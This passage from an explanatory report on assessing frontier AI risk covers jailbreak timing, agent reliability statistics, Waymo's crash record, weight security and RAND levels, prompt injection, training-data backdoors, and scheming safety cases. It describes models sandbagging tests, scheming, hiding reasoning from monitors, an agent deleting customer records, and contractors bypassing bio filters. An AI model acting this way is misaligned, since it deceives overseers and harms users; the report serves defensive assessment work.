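The margin depends heavily on how closely the red team's speed matches that of real attackers. Suppose real attackers get past the safeguards twice as fast as the testers did. If the chance of success rises evenly between the rows of the table, the 12-week group succeeds 4% of the time and the 36-week group 15%. The expected damage rises to $27 million. The model adds $19 million of that, almost twice the limit.

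Safeguards can also fail after release, when far more people will be looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets an answer to any request. The risk did not jump at once, because attackers still needed weeks or months to finish their work. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit. They assume the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. The red team has to keep working after release for the developer to notice a jailbreak in time.

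This reasoning fails for crimes that need only a few answers. A scammer who wants one convincing letter could get it minutes after a jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within a month would be far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast harms as an open problem.

They also list the assumptions behind their formula, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a capable model might lead more people to try. If it doubled the attempts in the invented example to 40, the expected damage with safeguards would be $32 million, and the model would add $24 million instead of $8 million. A cautious developer would use the higher number of attempts.

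The two groups of researchers disagree about whether such figures belong in a safety argument. Goemans and colleagues avoid setting a numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet calculate the risk from frontier AI reliably, and giving a number would imply more rigour than exists. Clymer and colleagues call their own formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but consider an uncertain model better than none. Much of their evidence is expert judgement, including the claim that attackers have no other way to do large-scale harm with the model. The $8 million total in the invented example deserves little trust for the same reason. The calculation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. In this example, it shows that the company should spend any additional money on better testers.

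### When anyone can download the weights

A safeguards argument depends on the developer controlling access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The extra time E(r) in the formula then falls to almost zero, so the invented model would add close to $64 million of expected damage a year.

A developer can't take back a published model. Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight, because it can't rely on a plan to withdraw the model later. An inability argument would have to hold for as long as people keep copies, even against attackers who combine the model with tools that don't exist yet.

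One alternative is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not survive further training. Another alternative is to make society better able to withstand attacks, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in water suppliers' software before criminals find them. This reduces an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, whichever model the attacker uses.

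Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. But The Decoder reports that the gap was wider on cyber ranges than on separate tasks, and AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

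Open-weight models also create a problem for how developers calculate uplift. Suppose someone publishes one as capable as the company's. Attackers can now do $72 million of expected damage a year without the company's help. The company could remove all its safeguards and still report that its model adds nothing, and so could every other developer. Yet the total risk is nine times what it was. To prevent this, the company can report the total risk as well as its own contribution, and keep comparing both with the $8 million from before such models existed.

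## Assessing reliability

Even an aligned model with honest users makes mistakes, and an assessor has to show that they are rare enough. About 6 of the hospital agent's 730,000 drafts a year, or roughly one in 120,000, name the wrong strength of a drug that can kill. A test of a few hundred drafts would almost certainly miss these errors.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. They count it as a success when an agent that lacks information asks a person for help, but as a failure when an agent gets the right result through an unauthorised action. By that definition, the hospital agent fails if it orders the right medicine after opening patient files it had no permission to read.

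### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system fails at a rate p and the assessor runs n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up a failure.

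A thousand trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the assessor would need three million trials without a failure.

To show that the hospital agent produces a dangerous draft less than once in 120,000, the team would need 360,000 drafts with no dangerous ones, which is six months of orders. An agent whose true rate is exactly at that limit would pass this test only one time in twenty, so the agent must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If one dangerous draft turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 570,000 drafts in total.

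The formula holds only if every trial adds new information. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 prescriptions, each run 20 times, and the agent always handles the same prescription the same way, the assessor has tested only 50 cases and the bound is 6%. When results within a group are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 3%.

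Failures in real use also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars from four companies dropped out of self-driving mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. When they treated these events as independent, Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independence would predict, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

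Running more trials doesn't help if they differ from real use. If 5% of the hospital's drafts are for children and the agent gets one in ten of these wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%. But a thousand trials on adults alone, with no failures, would suggest an upper bound of 0.3%, and a million would suggest a far lower one. Earlier trials also stop matching real use when the company updates the model or a wholesaler reorganises its catalogue, so Pan and colleagues want every such change documented and the affected parts tested again.

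### How reliable are today's agents?

Most published tests of AI agents give the average accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60% on a set of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and fails on the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance of success on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the second agent would solve about 99% of the tasks at least once, but only about 8% of them every time. A hospital could give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but could not rely on the second for any of them.

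Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, calculating its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04.

This is one of twelve measures that they applied to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general research assistance, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The measures fall into four groups:

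| Property | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied from run to run in all models; small models were often at least as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, changed data formats, and tool failures injected with a probability of 20% | Most models coped with failures and new formats; many still stumbled over rephrased instructions |
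| Predictability | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence matched average accuracy better in recent models; telling successes from failures improved only in customer service |
| Severity | A language model looked for broken rules in the customer service tasks and graded the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

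Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably.

The two parts of predictability matter for different decisions. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every draft and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a pharmacist decide which drafts to check first. To help with that, the agent has to be less confident in the drafts it gets wrong than in the ones it gets right, and this is the ability that improved little on GAIA.

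Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their severity score has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average harm, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that causes low-severity harm in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one that causes high-severity harm in 1%. A hospital would need a much steeper scale or a separate count of potentially fatal errors.

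A model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, as Rabanser and colleagues accept, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs to be measured separately. Their evidence is limited to two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. The customer service set had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. An agent that never failed on the remaining 26 could still have a true failure rate of 11%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released more capable models since, so the results may already understate how reliable the best agents are.

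### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Self-driving taxis have far more evidence from real use than AI agents do. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

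Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting in crashes where an airbag inflated, and these are also down by 82%.

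The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body in the US, reached a similar result with older data covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

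The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so it doesn't show that the cars are 82% safer than a careful driver. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. Still, no known flaw in the data can explain such a large reduction in injuries.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses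 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had already paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter closures.

The crash record and the ban are compatible, partly because the 82% covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has too few miles there. The record also counts only crashes, so it omits a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone, even though the next car to do so might encounter a road worker.

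A rare situation can also be very dangerous while barely changing the average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 went through a closure, and the cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate (both figures are invented). Over 271 million miles, this would add about one injury crash to the 180, even though the cars would be unfit to drive near construction sites. The regulator also had reason to worry because the cars kept making the same error after Waymo had tried to correct it.

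### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the method. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Below it, the company divides hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and the operation of the service, which includes dispatching and remote assistance. For each layer, it sets acceptance criteria, along with measurable indicators and target values that would show whether the system meets them. Reviewers then check whether the argument supports the top claim, whether each piece of evidence is credible, and whether the company carries out its methods as described.

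Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve readiness criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, introduces a new vehicle or expands to a new area. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. After release, Waymo uses crash data to test whether its predictions were right.

The company needs predictions because crash data arrive too late. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so a new software version would have to drive 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is safer than human drivers by this measure. Waymo's fleet can drive that far in weeks. Showing that the new version matches Waymo's own record, about 0.01 per million, would take around 300 million miles, more than the fleet had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. For this reason, Waymo pools the results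 of all its versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes to software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so quickly, which helps but doesn't rule out a bad update.

Outsiders can check only part of the safety case. Favarò and colleagues call their publication a methods paper and don't present the case itself. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case and its remote assistance, and Waymo (2025) announced that both followed the relevant industry guidance. These audits covered procedures, so they can't establish that a car will recognise a closed lane.

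### Safeguards against mistakes

If testing can't show that an agent's mistakes are rare enough, the developer can try to stop them before they do damage. Pan and colleagues recommend first checking every consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a record, with a separate program that the agent can't alter or switch off. The program applies fixed rules and can block the action, pause it or refer it to a person. The hospital's list of permitted strengths works this way. So does the separation between test and live databases that Replit introduced after its agent deleted a customer's records in 2025.

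Rules that check each action separately can miss a harmful series of actions. If the hospital caps each order at one week's supply, the agent can still draft ten such orders for the same drug in a morning. Pan and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks the whole sequence. They also want actions to be reversible where possible. If a wholesaler holds orders for an hour before dispatch, the hospital has time to cancel them.

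A second AI system can check the first, but copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the agent makes an error once in 10,000 drafts and the checker misses one error in 20. If their failures were independent, one draft in 200,000 would contain an undetected error. If shared weaknesses make the checker miss half of the agent's errors, the figure is at least one in 20,000. A simple program or a person is often a better check than another copy of the model, because programs and people fail in different ways from the agent.

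Staged release limits the damage while evidence builds up. The hospital group might start with one ward that needs 40 drafts a day. After 75 days without a dangerous draft, the upper bound is one in 1,000. On that ward, this would mean at most one dangerous draft every 25 days for the pharmacist to catch. Across all six hospitals it could mean two a day, so the group should expand in steps and recalculate at each one. The first ward also has to resemble the later ones. The group would learn little about intensive care from a ward that mostly orders vitamins. Rare conditions can escape even a slow release such as Waymo's, which involved years of testing on freeways before the company began taking passengers there in November 2025.

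An agent should also be allowed to do less on its own when the stakes are higher. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable without that person. When an action could kill someone, the group may never collect enough failure-free trials to justify removing the human check.

### When the human check fails

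Automation bias can make the pharmacist's approval a weaker check. Similarly, IIHS warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get tired from the monotony, and that many trust the technology too much. A pharmacist who checks 400 drafts a day would come across a wrong strength about once in 25 working days, and a dangerous one about once in 300.

The hospital can measure how well the pharmacists' check works by planting wrong drafts and intercepting any that are approved before they reach the wholesaler. The planted drafts should contain errors that the list of permitted strengths doesn't catch, because only a pharmacist can stop those. If pharmacists miss 20 of 400 planted drafts, the miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. Even at 8%, about 0.05 dangerous orders a year would reach a ward, half the limit of 0.1. Without planted drafts, the team would need 30 years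 free of dangerous orders to show that it meets the limit.

Pharmacists who know that a wrong draft could turn up any day will also read more carefully, so the result holds only while the hospital keeps planting errors. The hospital would also have to repeat the measurement if the workload grew.

Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, respond only when a car requests help with an unusual situation, and the car stays in control. This spares them the monotony of constant supervision, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it classifies a closed lane as open, for example, nothing would prompt a request.

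### Proof instead of testing

For ordinary software, formal verification can avoid the 3/n bound. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it does so for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an early success, CompCert, a verified compiler that translates programs written in C into machine code.

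Such proofs used to take experts years. The one for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make these proofs much cheaper and that a model's tendency to invent things would do little harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Suppose someone proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, as long as it runs one task at a time. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or several tasks running at once, and the program could still give wrong answers.

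A proof about the software around a model also doesn't show that the model's answers are right. "Order the correct medicine" depends on what a doctor meant and what a patient needs, and nobody can yet state that as a mathematical property. But the hospital could prove that the ordering program never sends an order without a pharmacist's approval, or with a strength that isn't on the list of allowed strengths. This would hold whatever the agent wrote, even if a hidden instruction in an email had hijacked the agent. The proof would not show that the list is correct. If someone typed 100 milligrams where the ward needs 10, the verified program would block the correct order and let the tenfold dose through to the pharmacist.

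## Assessing security against theft and tampering

A proof about the hospital's ordering program is no help if an intruder edits the list of approved strengths or replaces the program. Test results have the same weakness because they describe only the model and setup that were tested. An assessor who relies on test results also needs evidence that nobody has tampered with the model or stolen it.

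This section covers protecting an AI system, while the misuse assessment covers stopping people who use one to attack others. The two are connected because attackers can also use a model that is good at hacking to attack the company that built it.

### What needs protecting

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on model weights. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, but a thief who has the weights only has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because they take up terabytes, while an engineer can remember the model's design. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the work to such ideas, which someone can reveal in a brief conversation.

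Training data need protection because anyone who can add to them can influence what the model learns. An attacker might also change or exploit a running agent's instructions, tools and permissions. Attackers can also gain access through the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, equipment and services that a developer depends on.

In the invented example, the company guards the weights and training data, while the hospital group guards the agent's instructions, its login to the ordering system and the list of approved strengths. Neither controls the wholesalers' catalogues, which the agent reads every day. Both also have to consider insiders, such as an engineer who copies the weights or a technician who edits the list.

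### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

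| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
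| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its model through a forgotten second copy.

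Because model weights are large, limiting outgoing data can make them slow to steal. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 20 gigabytes a day leave the data centre (both figures are invented), a thief would need 100 days to copy it out. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Shah and colleagues propose that researchers do their ordinary work through restricted interfaces, so that few people could copy the weights on their own.

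The lower levels are better supported than the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not poisoned training data or most hidden instructions, so a high level is little evidence of protection against tampering. RAND categorized attackers in 2024, before AI models could break into well-defended networks cheaply. A criminal group with such a model may now belong in a higher category.

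### Where developers say they stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. When it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, Anthropic (2026) quoted this judgement as an example of why one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone.

Anthropic uses its own scale, on which the ASL-3 standard, in force since May 2025, is supposed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the standard as covering criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state attacks, which is close to RAND's SL3. The post objects that corporate spies would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to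 the version history of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the 2026 policy again requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

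Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes the company's progress up to 19 October. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on physical security to match. Another prototype checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help detect a swapped model. Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

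OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-person approval for access to unreleased weights, staff screening, and limits on what running models can send out. Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's framework claims that the company meets a RAND security level. Outsiders can see which kinds of measures the companies say they use, but can't tell from a list which attackers those measures would stop.

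### How theft undoes the safeguards against misuse

Because a thief can remove a model's safeguards, the misuse assessment depends on security. Suppose a model would cause an expected harm of 1.0 without safeguards and 0.05 with them, and there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights. The expected harm is then

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.0975

which is almost double the 0.05 that the misuse assessment reported. Even perfect safeguards would leave 0.05. If s is the harm that remains with safeguards and q is the chance of theft, the total is s + q − sq. The two quantities play the same part in this formula, so halving either of them lowers the total to about 0.074. A company that has spent years improving its filters may find better security the cheaper way to reduce the harm.

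The result can change a decision. In the invented water supplier example, the model added $8 million of expected damage a year with its safeguards and $64 million without them, and the limit was $10 million. A 5% chance of theft raises the expected damage from $8 million to $10.8 million. The company stays within its limit only if the chance of theft is below about 3.6%.

This calculation assumes that a theft happens at the start of the year and that the stolen copy reaches everyone who would misuse it. A state that stole the weights might keep them to itself, which would do little to help petty criminals but could lead to more sophisticated attacks. The calculation also covers only one year, but nobody can reverse a theft. At 5% a year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights reaches 14% after three years.

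People can also get around safeguards without stealing a model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the route the day it received the tip, and nobody took any weights. An assessor has to count every route to an unfiltered model, including test versions and suppliers' accounts.

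### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a language model will read, and it requires no break-in. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one sequence of text. It has been trained to follow instructions but has no fully reliable way to distinguish who wrote which part. Someone who can email the hospital or edit a wholesaler's catalogue can therefore try to give the agent orders.

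As long as a pharmacist approves every order, a hidden instruction to order too much of a drug produces only a draft. Leaks are harder to notice. The agent sees prescriptions, and if the order form has a free-text field for the wholesaler, a hijacked agent could put a patient's name in it. The pharmacist, who is checking the medicines and strengths, might approve the order. The hospital can prevent this leak by replacing the field with a short menu of fixed options.

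To test an agent, assessors can plant harmless instructions in copies of real emails and count how often the agent follows them. If it ignored all 300, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% on that rate, but only for emails like those 300. The result needs more caution than a test of ordinary mistakes because an attacker can keep changing the wording until one version works and then reuse it. Testers should therefore be free to adapt to what they see, and should report how much effort a success took. Shah and colleagues give the red teams that test misuse safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and the same approach makes sense here.

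A filter for suspicious text can catch some hidden instructions, but the hospital still needs the separate program that limits what the agent can order.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model by secretly adding training examples that teach it something its developer doesn't want. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger, such as a name. Ordinary tests easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

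A few poisoned examples can create a backdoor in a model even when the rest of its training data is clean. In experiments in 2025, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the researchers added. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger.

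In the main experiment, researchers instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. But a copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the Michael lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

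Clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data even without subliminal learning, in which a model picks up habits from apparently unrelated text written by a copy of itself. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled as 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5%.

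The effect extends to harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at graded tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the share rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

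Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the training process could link the German to either. It favours the task, which never comes up in conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence of German, which leaves the name as the only thing to link it to. For clean examples of exactly the same kind, their simple statistical model is

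L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where L is the share of the habit that appears when someone uses the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. These values resemble the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula also fails to explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

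The finding shows that testing a supplier's data on its own can miss a backdoor. Suppose the invented company buys 5,000 examples from a supplier, trains a test copy on them alone and finds nothing wrong. It then mixes them with 100,000 similar examples of its own, and the released model has a backdoor. Testing a copy trained on the full mixture is better, although the testers could still miss the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that marks where data came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing, but they have not tested this.

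Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data that the researchers had poisoned. They didn't test initial training or full retraining of larger models. Similarity also mattered, since the German disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. The experiments are good evidence that checking a dataset separately can miss a backdoor, but they don't show how likely an attack is.

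### What evidence counts

In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what an insider could do. SL4 adds repeated attempts to copy out the weights. Starting some tests from an employee's account is useful because a company can't assume its outer defences will always hold.

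Access records should show who used the weights, when, and who approved it. The records are weak evidence if those people can edit them, so SL4 includes hardware protection for them. A company can also use decoys. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights, which no employee has a legitimate reason to open.

Independent reviewers can check whether the company does what it describes. OpenAI cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether controls worked over a period of time. Such audits can find a missing control, but they don't establish whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the existing controls.

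Detecting no break-ins is weak evidence that the most capable attackers haven't broken in. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has broken in, and the company would notice such a break-in 10% of the time. If it notices nothing, the chance falls only to about 18% (0.18/0.98). For a criminal group whose break-ins the company would notice 90% of the time, noticing nothing lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%. These figures are invented, but RAND reports that most break-ins by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

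Penetration testers can't fully imitate state attackers. A state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can bribe or threaten staff. Estimating the price of an attack can also mislead, because a flaw might cost $500,000 to find, but a state that already has it can use it against another target for much less.

### Why safety and security arguments have been separate

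Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite attempts to combine them, and cite earlier work that found significant differences between the two fields. One difference is that an attacker can study the safety report to find weaknesses, whereas a worn valve fails without intent. Improving safety can also weaken security, and vice versa. For example, a hospital door that unlocks in a fire is safer for patients but makes theft easier.

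The need for secrecy also makes security harder to assess. A safety argument benefits from many critical readers, but publishing a detailed security argument could help an attacker. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly for this reason.

Separate teams and documents can therefore make sense for AI, as long as the connection between them is explicit. The company can state openly that its misuse argument assumes a chance of theft below 3.6% a year. Reviewers with access to the confidential details can then judge whether that assumption is reasonable. If someone steals the weights, the company has to withdraw the argument.

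## Assessing misalignment as one part of the whole

Security measures protect a model from intruders, but they do little to stop the model itself from misusing the access and permissions it already has. An assessor also has to consider whether a model that nobody has stolen, poisoned or hijacked might knowingly work against its developer. Such a model could distort the other tests in the assessment, for example by deliberately scoring low on a hacking test and so passing as harmless.

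### What an assessor can claim

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments an assessor can use. It focuses on scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. A system that openly pursues the wrong goal is easier to notice and correct.

They split the probability that a scheming system causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

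P(unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it schemes)

An assessor who can show that one factor is close to zero doesn't need the other two. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the factors accurately, but they find the formula useful for organising the argument. It leads to five possible claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
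|---|---|---|
| The system can't scheme | Tests of whether it understands its own situation and can plan covertly | It reasons without writing its reasoning down |
| It couldn't do severe harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities, with no safeguards in place | It underperforms on purpose |
| Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Exercises in which a red team plays the misaligned system | The system finds a way that the red team missed |
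| It shows no tendency to try | Staged situations in which it could misbehave | It recognises that they are staged |
| Its training gives reason to trust it | Evidence that conditions known to produce scheming were absent | Other conditions produce scheming too |

Balesni and colleagues would base a safety case on the first three claims and use the last two only as support. They considered the science behind arguments about a model's alignment too immature for a safety case to rely mainly on them. The claim about safeguards lets an assessor reach a conclusion even while assuming the worst about the model's alignment.

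The hospital agent shows how demanding that assumption is (all figures are invented). Pharmacists miss about 5% of accidental errors, but an agent set on harming a patient could make its draft harder to catch by choosing a plausible strength and sending it at the busiest hour. The hospital group has testers instruct a copy of the agent to get dangerous drafts approved, and 40 out of 200 get through. At that rate, the limit of 0.1 dangerous orders a year allows one real attempt every two years, or one in about 1.5 million drafts. No practical test could show that the agent tries so rarely. The group could stop the agent from drafting orders for these drugs. If it instead decides that such an attempt is far-fetched, it is relying on a claim about the agent's tendencies and should record that in the hazard log.

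### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, the best public agents could do tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and Balesni and colleagues thought models were only on the verge of being able to reason about scheming. They noted that scheming is much easier to detect in a system that can reason only in readable text. Most language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor, often another AI model, can read it.

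That advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave topics out without being told.

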